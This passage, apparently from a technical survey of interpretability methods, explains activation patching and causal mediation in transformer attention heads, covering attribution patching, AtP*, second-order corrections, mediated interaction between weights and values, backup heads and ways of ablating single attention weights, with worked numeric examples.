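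The swap shows that attention in layer 19 influences the coordinates. The comparison of centres alone could not show this because it is only a correlation, and attention could follow the objects in a layer that has no influence on the coordinates. Repeating the swap head by head revealed a group of "search heads" in layer 19, and removing them made the model substantially worse at the task. Haputhanthri and colleagues found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL.

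They also let the model continue after a swap to see which object it would point to next. In these tests, A comes before B in the model's usual order.

| Swap | What the model did next |
|---|---|
| A's map replaced with B's | Continued with the object after B, skipping those between A and B |
| B's map replaced with A's | Went on to B and then to the objects after it |
| A's and B's maps exchanged | Continued after B as usual, but after pointing to A it resumed from the furthest object already counted |

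Pointing the model's attention to A a second time didn't send it back to the object after A, as it should have if attention alone determined the next object. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that the model follows a fixed order and keeps a record of what it has counted. That record may just be the generated text, since the model can read any coordinates it has written at every later step, and the swap doesn't change them. An effect measured over several steps of generation therefore includes both what passes through later layers and what the model reads back from its own output.

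### Searching for sets of heads

Swapping heads one at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination. Testing every combination is impractical, since even GPT-2 small has about 770 trillion possible sets of 10 heads. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, ACL 2026) presents a faster search.

They give each head i a dial mᵢ between 0 and 1 and mix its two attention rows:

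used row = (1 − mᵢ) × current row + mᵢ × row from the changed run

Setting the dial to 0 leaves the head unchanged, and setting it to 1 swaps the attention weights completely. Intermediate settings are possible because a weighted average of two rows that each sum to one also sums to one. In our running example, a setting of 0.5 averages (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to give (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

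Since the dials move continuously, gradient descent can adjust all of them at once. Yan and colleagues minimize

1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ × Σ mᵢ + λ₂ × Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The first term favors a large effect on the output. The λ₁ term penalizes every head in use, which keeps the set small. The λ₂ term is largest when a dial is at 0.5 and zero when it is at 0 or 1, so it pushes each head to be fully included or fully excluded. The search starts with every dial at 0.5, raises both penalties gradually, and stops when few enough dials remain above 0.5.

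Yan and colleagues compared this with two methods that Vig and colleagues had used. "Top-k" measures each head separately and takes the k best. "Greedy" adds heads one at a time, testing every remaining head at each step. The table gives the results on Winobias and the running time in minutes when each method selects 40% of the heads.

| Model | Top-k | Greedy | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
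| GPT-2 small | 0.114 (1.5 min) | 0.120 (68 min) | 0.119 (2.6 min) |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.388 (8.2 min) | 0.420 (1,002 min) | 0.404 (5.3 min) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.539 (63 min) | not run | 0.576 (11 min) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.092 (32 min) | not run | 0.097 (9.4 min) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.415 (27 min) | not run | 2.747 (5.8 min) |

On Winogender with GPT-2 medium, the gradient search was 1.76 times as fast as top-k and 229 times as fast as greedy. In most models it is mainly a faster way to get close to the greedy result, and it improves only slightly on top-k. Llama-3.2-1B is the exception. On Winogender, as the share of heads selected in that model rose from 10% to 40%, top-k's effect fell from 0.450 to 0.366, while the gradient search's effect rose from 0.366 to 2.449. This shows that the heads that look best individually can be a poor set.

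But a larger effect isn't necessarily better evidence about what the model does. All three methods search for sets of heads that change the output as much as possible, and such a set can have a larger effect than changing the whole input. This seems to have happened on the full set of 44 Winogender sentences. Vig and colleagues measured a total effect of 0.040 for GPT-2 small, whereas 40% of its heads gave 0.049 in the gradient search and 0.050 in the greedy one. The papers may average word probabilities slightly differently, but Yan and colleagues also report that about half of the heads raise the effect and half lower it. Choosing mainly heads that raise it would produce this kind of excess.

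Tanyel and Ayvaz analyse the same problem for methods that learn which part of a vector to patch. If a vector consists of perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the remaining parts moves the output in the opposite direction. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole vector next to that of the selected part. For sets of heads, the equivalent is to report the effect of swapping every head next to that of the selected set.

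### Estimating effects from a gradient

Exact patching needs at least one run for every component. That is manageable for 144 heads, but Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the output with respect to every internal quantity.

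In the notation used earlier, where M(x) is the mediator's value under input x and Y is the output, the estimate is

estimated effect = (M(x₁) − M(x₀)) · ∂Y/∂m

with the gradient ∂Y/∂m taken in the base run. We multiply how far the mediator would move by how steeply the output responds to a small movement.

For the attention row in the running example, the gradient is the list of base values, 1, 4 and 10. The weights change by −0.4, 0 and 0.4, so the estimate is −0.4 + 0 + 4.0 = 3.6. This is exactly the effect we found earlier by patching, because the output of a head is linear in its weights. In a real model, error enters after the head, where the change passes through normalization, feed-forward networks and the attention of later layers. If we patch a query or a key instead of the weights, the head's own softmax introduces additional error before the weighted sum.

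### When the softmax is saturated

With two tokens, the softmax depends only on the gap between their scores, d = s₁ − s₂. The first token's weight is

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

and its slope is a(1 − a). The slope is greatest, at 0.25, when the tokens share the attention equally. It is close to zero when either token has nearly all of it, and the softmax is then saturated.

Suppose the first of two tokens scores 6 higher than the second in the base run, so its weight is 0.998. In the changed run, a different key lowers the first token's score by 8, so it now scores 2 lower than the second. Its weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878. Attribution patching uses only the slope at the starting point, 0.0025, and predicts a change of −8 × 0.0025, or about −0.02. If the tokens' values are 1 and 4, the output rises by 2.63 but the estimate is 0.06, so the key would look irrelevant even though it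 redirected most of the head's attention.

The same thing happens when a token's attention weight α is close to zero. Its score has to rise by about log(1/α) before the token gets half of the attention. For a weight of 0.001 that is nearly 7, and the slope at the starting score gives hardly any sign of how much the weight will eventually increase.

The estimate can also be far too large. If the gap starts at 0 and rises to 6, the slope of 0.25 predicts that the weight will increase by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2, which is impossible because an attention weight can't exceed 1. Kramár and colleagues worry less about overestimates because they use attribution patching to draw up a shortlist of components and then check it with exact patching. The check catches components that looked too important, but not those that were wrongly left off the shortlist.

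Real rows have more than two tokens, but when only one key changes, the other scores stay fixed, and the weight of that key's token follows the same S-shaped curve.

### Recomputing the softmax

AtP\*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, avoids the problem by applying the gradient after the softmax instead of before it. For a changed query, it combines the new query with the base run's keys, computes the resulting attention row exactly, and then uses the gradient for the rest of the model:

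estimated effect = Σⱼ (new aⱼ − base aⱼ) × ∂Y/∂aⱼ

In the two-token example, the new row is exact, so the estimate of 0.878 × 3 = 2.63 is correct. The new row's weights also always lie between 0 and 1, whereas a row predicted from slopes can have weights outside that range.

Keys take more computation because every later token attends to them. Changing one key alters one score in each of those tokens' rows, so the method has to recompute all the rows and add up their contributions. The computation for a naive implementation grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues found a way to use only about as much computation as ordinary attention, so the correction for all queries and keys together takes less than two runs of the model.

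The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On the largest model, with the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Replacing many of these queries and keys greatly changed at least one attention weight, as we would expect if saturation was the cause. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of these errors.

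AtP\* also includes a fix for a different error. A component can influence the output both directly and through later layers, and if the two influences nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimate close to zero. The fix runs one extra backward pass per layer, with that layer's contribution to the gradient removed, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

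AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the components left off the shortlist. From the results, they calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any omitted component.

### Adding a second-order correction

Recomputing one softmax leaves the rest of the model as a linear approximation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from there. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

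estimated effect = δ · ∂Y/∂m + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the mediator and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output. H measures how the gradient changes as the mediator changes. It is far too large to compute in full, but the formula uses only its product with δ, which takes one additional backward pass.

A single correction works if the output curves gently over the change δ. When δ is large, Zhang and Wang divide it into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one. The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of K, while the amount of computation grows in proportion to K.

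The steps can be necessary because the slope and curvature are both almost zero on the flat part of the softmax, as in the two-token example.

| Estimate when the key changes | Change in first weight | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.878 | +2.63 |
| Attribution patching | −0.020 | +0.06 |
| Second-order, one step | −0.098 | +0.29 |
| Second-order, five steps | −0.920 | +2.76 |

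One step still misses nearly 90% of the effect, but five steps come within 5% of it because the later ones start from the steep part of the curve.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The table shows results for attention heads on two tasks. The name task uses sentences like the earlier one about Alice and Bob, and in the factual task the model must complete a fact.

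| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the name task, five steps removed more than 80% of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, one step made the estimates worse because the change in activations was too large for a single quadratic curve to approximate. On the factual task, the error remained large regardless of the number of steps. This may be partly because the factual prompts had a random token in place of the third token, which is a cruder change than swapping two names.

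Zhang and Wang describe local repairs such as AtP\* as structurally incomplete. They found that the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the curvature of the patched component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. This is a good argument against correcting a neuron's effect by looking only at that neuron, but it applies less to AtP\*, which recomputes a softmax exactly instead of estimating its curvature. Zhang and Wang also left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works with smaller units, such as separate queries and keys. For those units, it makes sense to combine the methods by recomputing the head's own softmax and using the second-order term for everything after it.

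The second-order term also helps identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and treat a ratio above about 0.3 as a warning. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The method also flagged a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names, which had a ratio of 1.32. Attribution patching underestimated the head's effect by a factor of more than four and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

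Another way to correct the estimates is to measure a few effects exactly and see how far off the gradient estimates were. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, and that a component's error usually recurs from prompt to prompt. On one prompt, shifting all the unmeasured estimates by the median error of a small sample reduced the average error by up to 26%, compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates. The gain was greater for averages over many prompts. For attention heads on factual completion, where the second-order correction had achieved little, adding each head's average error from earlier prompts reduced the error of its average effect by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues project that within a few thousand prompts, the method will save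 as much computation as the exact measurements require.

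## Why separately measured effects do not add up

In the running example, the pure indirect effect of the attention weights is 6.4 − 2.8 = +3.6, and the direct effect is 1.8 − 2.8 = −1.0. These add up to +2.6, but changing the whole input raises the output by only 1.0. The remaining −1.6 comes from the weights and the values changing together, not from measurement error, since all three measurements are exact.

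### The missing term

Let aⱼ and vⱼ be token j's weight and value in the base run, and let Δaⱼ and Δvⱼ be how much each one changes. The output of the changed run is the sum of (aⱼ + Δaⱼ)(vⱼ + Δvⱼ) over the tokens. Multiplying this out and subtracting the base output gives

total effect = Σ Δaⱼvⱼ + Σ aⱼΔvⱼ + Σ ΔaⱼΔvⱼ

The first sum is the pure indirect effect of the weights and the second is the direct effect. The third is the missing term.

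| Token | Change in weight | Change in value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.4 | −4 | −1.6 |

The mediated interaction comes entirely from the third token, which gains 0.4 of the attention while its value drops from 10 to 6. The pure indirect effect measures the extra attention with the value still at 10, and the direct effect measures the drop in value with the attention still at 0.1. The total indirect effect uses the new values, so it is 3.8 − 1.8 = 2.0. Subtracting the pure indirect effect gives the mediated interaction, 2.0 − 3.6 = −1.6.

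Weights and values interact because the head multiplies them. The interaction is zero if no token changes in both weight and value. It is also zero if every value changes by the same amount, because the weight changes sum to zero. The formula also applies to gate weights, with expert outputs in place of values.

### Two directions of patching

The same gap can appear for any mediator in a transformer. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove, noising and denoising differ by this interaction. With the corrupted run as the base, the total indirect effect from noising equals the pure indirect effect from denoising plus

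mediated interaction = Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₁, M(x₀)) + Y(x₀, M(x₀))

In the running example, this is 3.8 − 6.4 − 1.8 + 2.8 = −1.6. The formula needs four outputs, two of them from unpatched runs.

The idea comes from epidemiology, where VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, split the usual indirect effect into a pure part and an interactive part. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, illustrate the difference with two simplified diseases. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but it heals if the reflux stops. This effect is a mediated interaction because the inflammation matters only while its cause is present. The effect of high doses of radiation on fertility is a pure indirect effect because the radiation damages the gonads permanently,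 so infertility follows even after the radiation has ended. Ikram and VanderWeele conclude that the interaction, which statisticians often treat as a nuisance, is information about the mechanism.

In most of their experiments, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch a head's output, which the model adds to the residual stream. Nothing multiplies the two at that point, so any interaction must arise later. They show that it equals

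δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is how far the head's output moves between the two inputs, δ_B is how far everything that bypasses the head moves, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction can be no larger than the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region. It disappears if the head doesn't move, if the bypass doesn't move, or if the rest of the model responds linearly.

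Zhang and Wang's second-order correction also used a Hessian, but with δ_M on both sides, to correct an estimate of the result of patching. The interaction, by contrast, involves the curvature between the mediator and everything else, and it remains even when the patching is exact.

Even when everything downstream of the head is linear, the effect of patching an attention row may not add to other separately measured effects. The running example is linear after the head, but the interaction is −1.6 because the head itself multiplies attention weights by values. In a real model, patching a row is subject to interactions from both this multiplication and downstream nonlinearities.

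### How much the two rankings differ

Researchers mostly use patching to rank components, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads by each effect and compared the two orders. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | How the prompts differ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
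| Completing a name | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Prompts from Vig and colleagues | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| Completing a name | Unrelated names replace all the names | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model reads that an event lasted from, say, 1732 to "17" and should continue with a number above 32. On the last two tasks, the correlation was lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL, where the choice of direction almost completely determines which heads look important.

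The bound explains why the interaction is hard to see when the prompts are similar. Replacing "she" with "he" changes both the head and its bypass only slightly, and the interaction depends on the product of the two changes. Vig and colleagues found that the pure and total indirect effects of attention heads were nearly equal on WinoBias and assumed no interaction. Their design also limits the interaction inside the head, because the pronoun is the only token whose value vector changes.

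But close prompts don't guarantee that the noising and denoising rankings agree, as the rank correlation of 0.603 for the gender task shows. Rank correlation counts every head equally, so small interactions may be reordering heads that have little effect. Choosing close prompts can also remove the effect a researcher is looking for. When the two names trade places, the two rankings nearly match, but all four induction heads, which help locate the repeated name, drop out of the top 26. With unrelated names, one of them ranks second.

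Benchmarks can also hide the interaction. Some use small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from hand-written code, so researchers know the right answer in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component they patched. A localization method can therefore do well on those models even if it does not account for interaction.

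### Heads that look unimportant

Completing "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" is the best example of how the interaction affects individual heads, because Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2023 by knocking out whole groups of heads. "Name mover" heads copy the answer, and S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured 1,000 prompt pairs. The output is the model's logit (raw score) for the correct name minus its logit for the wrong one. The base prompt uses unrelated names and repeats none of them. Below, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and ranks are out of 144.

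| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Total indirect effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.58 (1) | +0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.48 (4) | +0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| L5H5 | Helps locate the repeated name | +0.02 (19) | +1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.21 (1) | +1.24 |

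L9H6 is the second most helpful head in one direction and the third most harmful in the other. L8H6 goes from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. It can do little in the base run because no name repeats there, so there is nothing to steer away from.

Negative interactions like those of the name movers can arise when other heads make up for a loss, which researchers call self-repair. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the output of all three name movers to zero. The gap between the two logits fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To confirm that the backups were responsible, they removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their normal outputs, and the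 gap shrank by a further 0.57.

No method that measures one head at a time in the intact model is guaranteed to find a backup head. Gong and colleagues prove this with a head that does nothing until another head fails. In the intact model, it can have the same output, gradient and ablation effect as a head that never does anything.

A negative interaction is not always a sign of a backup, because a head's mediated interaction describes its relationship with the whole rest of the model, while a backup relationship is with particular heads. Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, and all four have negative interactions. Yet when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the name movers as well, three of the four had about the same effect as before. L10H2, whose interaction is close to zero, did act as a backup, and its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 switched from harming the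 task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

### Reporting both directions

Measuring in only one direction gives a definite quantity but misses some of the heads. The known circuit has 26 heads. The top 26 heads by total indirect effect include all nine that detect or locate the repeated name, while the top 26 by pure indirect effect include only one of those nine, L5H5. However, the four backups that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect and between 15th and 128th by total indirect effect.

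Reporting the effects in both directions and the difference between them takes one more patched run per component and avoids having to choose a direction. It also shows when a conclusion depends on the prompt. This is probably the best remedy for a single attention row, since it keeps the weights separate from the values and shows how much of the effect comes from both together. It can't show which other heads are involved.

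### Patching groups

Patching several components at once includes their interactions in the measured effect. For two components A and B,

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction of A and B

where all the effects are total indirect effects. In the Greater-Than task, patching the feed-forward network in layer 1 lowers the output by 0.374 and patching the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Patching both lowers it by 1.107. The cross-interaction of 0.216 suggests that the two networks partly back each other up, so each matters more once the other has gone.

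Larger sets of components have an interaction term for every subset of two or more. Ten heads have 1,013 such terms, and subtracting the individual effects from the joint effect gives only their sum. When the individual effects add up to nearly the joint effect, as in the results Vig and colleagues reported, the interaction terms may be small, or large positive and negative terms may have cancelled.

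The effect of patching a group of heads still depends on the rest of the model. Patching all 26 heads of the name circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help slightly while the circuit is intact, since patching them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been patched, they push the model towards the wrong name, so patching them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

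In the running example, grouping the weights with the values means patching the head's output. This leaves no interaction, but only because we no longer measure how much of the effect passed through the weights.

### Searching for interacting heads

Testing every group of heads is impossible, so researchers have proposed two methods for finding the important ones. In one, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head before and after they remove a known set of primary heads, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. Given one known backup head and one other head picked at random, the method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The backups didn't show up when they instead removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed.

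However, the researcher has to know the primary heads already. Evidence from elsewhere is also weaker. In 12 tests on four types of head, the ranking agreed with measured self-repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) presents JuntaLearner, a method that doesn't require a known primary set. It gives each head a number that controls how likely it is to be sampled. At each step it draws sets of heads, patches each set as a whole, and adjusts the numbers to favour sets with larger effects. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and then shrink to separate the members.

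The method can also pin some of the later heads to the values they had before the patch, so that they can't compensate. This is like freezing the attention of the unaltered heads in the Aunt Sally experiment. In the name circuit, ordinary patching gives the backups a larger effect than the name movers, 0.74 against 0.14. With pinning, the name movers have the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60.

The gains across tasks were more modest. The tests covered five tasks in each of three models. They scored the top-ranked heads on how much task performance remained when all the other heads were patched, how much was lost when the top-ranked heads were removed, and how much of that loss was specific to the task. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.59, 0.65 and 0.48, while patching heads one at a time and keeping the signs averaged 0.59, 0.64 and 0.47. Choosing the best setting for each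 task raised the scores to 0.61, 0.67 and 0.54, but the choice was based on the same scores, which inflates the result.

Pinning all the later heads lowered every score in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen3-1.7B it improved only specificity. Patching sets of heads seems to be more useful than pinning, because training on shrinking sets beat training on single heads in all three models. It also saves time on large models. On the slowest task, the method took about 15 minutes with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. However, it only ranks the heads and does not measure the size of each head's effect.

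### Fixing the other mediators

Statisticians face a similar problem when several mediators influence one another in an unknown order. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, proposed measuring each mediator's effect by shifting its distribution from that of one condition to that of the other, while holding the distributions of the other mediators fixed. Each person receives a random draw from these distributions, so the method doesn't require knowing what value that person would have had. A final term covers what the separate effects leave out because the mediators depend on one another.

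Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models*, write this out for any number of mediators. The first one moves while the rest stay at their base distributions, then the second moves with the first already changed, and so on. They also note that a random draw equals the actual value when only one value is possible. That is the situation for a network with a fixed pair of prompts, so the final term disappears and the steps add up exactly. If we treat the weights and values in the running example as two mediators, the result is:

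| Order | Effect of weights | Effect of values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights move first | +3.6 | −2.6 | +1.0 |
| Values move first | +2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Average of the two | +2.8 | −1.8 | +1.0 |

The whole interaction of −1.6 is attributed to whichever mediator is changed second. Loh and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different orders to see how much the results change. Averaging each mediator's effect over the orders gives the Shapley values, which here divide the interaction equally between the two mediators. This equal split is a convention, and nothing in the model makes half of the interaction attributable to the weights.

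Interventional effects also exclude anything that passes through later mediators, which prevents double counting and blocks self-repair. But an S-inhibition head works mainly by changing what the name mover heads attend to, so if those heads are also mediators, most of its effect will be attributed to them.

Drawing mediators at random from many prompts can also produce an effect that occurs in none of them. Vansteelandt and Daniel give the example of smoking during pregnancy, which affects asthma only in children with a certain genotype. Suppose a campaign reduces smoking only among mothers whose children lack that genotype. No child benefits, yet the interventional effect through smoking isn't zero, because the analysis draws smoking and genotype independently. The final term has to correct for this. Similarly, a head might shift its attention only in prompts where the tokens have nearly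 equal values, so drawing weights and values from different prompts would show a spurious effect. Patching within each prompt pair and averaging afterwards avoids this, and is always possible in a network.

A more drastic option is to train the model to remove the interaction. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) attach a new output stage to an existing network, with a separate vector for each concept, such as "climb" or "dive" for an aircraft controller. During training, they penalize any difference between the effect of all the concepts together and the sum of their separate effects. This can make a new system easier to explain, but it doesn't help us measure the interactions in an already trained language model.

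All these methods assume that one mediator can be changed while the others are held fixed. This is possible for whole attention rows in different heads, but not for individual weights within a row, because the weights must sum to one.

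## Changing one weight when all must sum to one

To find out what the first token's attention weight of 0.6 does in the base run of the running example, we could set it to zero and see how the output of 2.8 changes. The other two weights add up to only 0.4, so we would also have to add 0.6 to them to make the row sum to one. If we add it all to the second token's weight, the row becomes (0, 0.9, 0.1) and the output rises by 1.8. If we add it all to the third token's weight, the row becomes (0, 0.3, 0.7) and the output rises by 5.4.

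For the second token, even the sign is open. Giving its 0.3 to the first token lowers the output by 0.9, while giving it to the third raises the output by 1.8. "The effect of this weight" has no definite value until we say where its share goes. In general, if token j loses its whole weight aⱼ, and the tokens that receive it have an average value of u (weighted by how much each one receives), the output changes by

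aⱼ(u − vⱼ)

The model doesn't determine u. The experimenter does, usually by choosing a convenient operation.

### Variables tied by definition

Spirtes and Scheines described this problem before transformers existed, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), using a hypothetical study of cholesterol and heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A patient with a medium total may have high LDL and low HDL, which gives a 0.8 probability of disease, or the reverse, which gives 0.1. With their numbers, the rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium could raise the risk by two thirds or cut it by four fifths.

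Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomized trial doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it produces a single number that depends on how the drug in the trial happened to lower cholesterol, and the data don't show this dependence. Spirtes and Scheines consider it more honest to report the whole range of possible effects, to average over assumed probabilities, or to answer "can't tell".

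Attention weights have the same structure. Setting the first token's weight to zero makes the other weights sum to one but doesn't determine how that total is divided among them. The effect is well defined only if the division doesn't matter. That would be true of cholesterol if the disease depended only on the total, and of attention if all the other tokens had the same value vector.

*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) turns this into a formal theory. Standard causal models assume that we can set every variable independently, but we can't do this for a total and its parts. In one of the paper's examples, the weather sets a temperature of 35 °C, and a researcher sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104. No consistent state exists, because the Celsius equation still gives 35. The researcher must first "disconnect" Celsius from its equation, and the conversion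 formula then makes it 40.

The same happens if we set the first attention weight to zero while the softmax still holds the others at 0.3 and 0.1. If we disconnect only the second weight from the softmax, it has to become 0.9. If we disconnect both the second and third weights, they can split the total of one in any way, so the output can be anything from 4 to 10.

### Five operations on one weight

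**Masking** sets token j's score to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponentials of the other scores stay the same, but they now have a smaller total, so each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − aⱼ). With o as the head's original output,

new output = (o − aⱼvⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ)

and subtracting o gives

change = aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ) × (o − vⱼ)

Engineers have also derived this formula to decide which tokens to evict from a language model's "KV cache". The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the program has to evict some of them when the cache gets too large. *PeekKV* (2026) proves that the formula is exact for one head and one query. Dividing by 1 − aⱼ is safe because the current token always keeps some of the attention. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) concludes that a token matters only if it receives attention *and* its value differs from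 the head's output. *CAOTE* (2025) shows that taking values into account can change which token to evict. This happens in the base run, where the third token has the smallest weight but masking the second changes the output less.

**Zeroing the weight without renormalization** deletes one term from the weighted sum:

change = −aⱼvⱼ

The remaining weights add up to 1 − aⱼ, so no softmax could have produced the row.

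**Zeroing the value vector** changes the output for that query by the same −aⱼvⱼ as zeroing the weight, but the weights still sum to one. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced this as "Value Zeroing", a way to measure how much tokens draw on one another. A weight belongs to one query, but every later token that attends to token j uses its value vector, so zeroing that vector normally changes the output for many queries.

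**A score bias** adds log η to the token's score. This multiplies its weight by η before the softmax rescales the row:

change = (1 − η)aⱼ(o − vⱼ) / (1 − (1 − η)aⱼ)

With η = 0 this is masking, with η = 1 nothing happens, and with η above 1 the token gains attention.

**Moving a share** δ from token j to token k leaves all other weights alone:

change = δ(vₖ − vⱼ)

The table gives the results for the base run, where the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the values are 1, 4 and 10.

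| Operation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | +2.7 | −0.51 | −0.8 |
| Zeroing the weight or the value | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Score bias with η = 0.5 | +0.77 | −0.21 | −0.38 |
| Moving the whole share to the other token with the lower value | +1.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Moving the whole share to the other token with the higher value | +5.4 | +1.8 | −0.6 |

The first token matters most under masking, and the second matters least. Zeroing reverses this order and changes the sign of the first token's effect. The first token's value is 1, which is positive, so zeroing lowers the sum by deleting its term. Masking removes the token from the average, which raises the average because 1 is below the head's output of 2.8.

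For a single head, masking and zeroing are more similar than they appear from these numbers. The masked output is the zeroed output divided by 1 − aⱼ. For the first token, this gives 2.2 / 0.4 = 5.5. In a real model, outputs are vectors, so the masked and zeroed outputs point in the same direction and differ only in length.

Renormalizing can bring the output closer to the original or move it further away. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) finds both effects when many tokens are removed at once. Renormalizing reduces the error when the removed and remaining tokens have similar average values, because the remaining tokens can then stand in for the removed ones. In the base run, renormalizing helps when we remove the second or third token, but it more than quadruples the change in the output when we remove the first.

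### What each operation tests

Masking tests what the head would output if the token were unavailable to it, which differs from deleting the token from the prompt. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, mask whole steps of a model's written reasoning in this way because it takes less computation than removing the text. They point out that deletion would also change the keys and values of all later steps, which masking does not account for. A later token may therefore still carry information from the masked one.

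Zeroing measures how much the token contributes to the sum. The three effects, −0.6, −1.2 and −1.0, add up to −2.8, which is the whole output with its sign reversed. Masking effects don't add up to anything useful. But zeroing uses a value of zero as its baseline, and zero may not represent "nothing" in the model. Suppose we add 10 to every value and subtract 10 from the head's output. Because the weights sum to one, the head still computes the same function, and the masking effects don't change. The zeroing effects become −6.6, −4.2 and −2.0, which moves the first token from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

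Adding a bias to a token's score shows how the output responds when that token matches the query better or worse. This suits questions about what causes attention, because features such as the "name of aunt or uncle" feature that Kamath and colleagues removed act on scores. Moving a share of attention from one token to another compares the two directly, so it is the natural choice for asking why a head attends to "Alice" and not "Bob".

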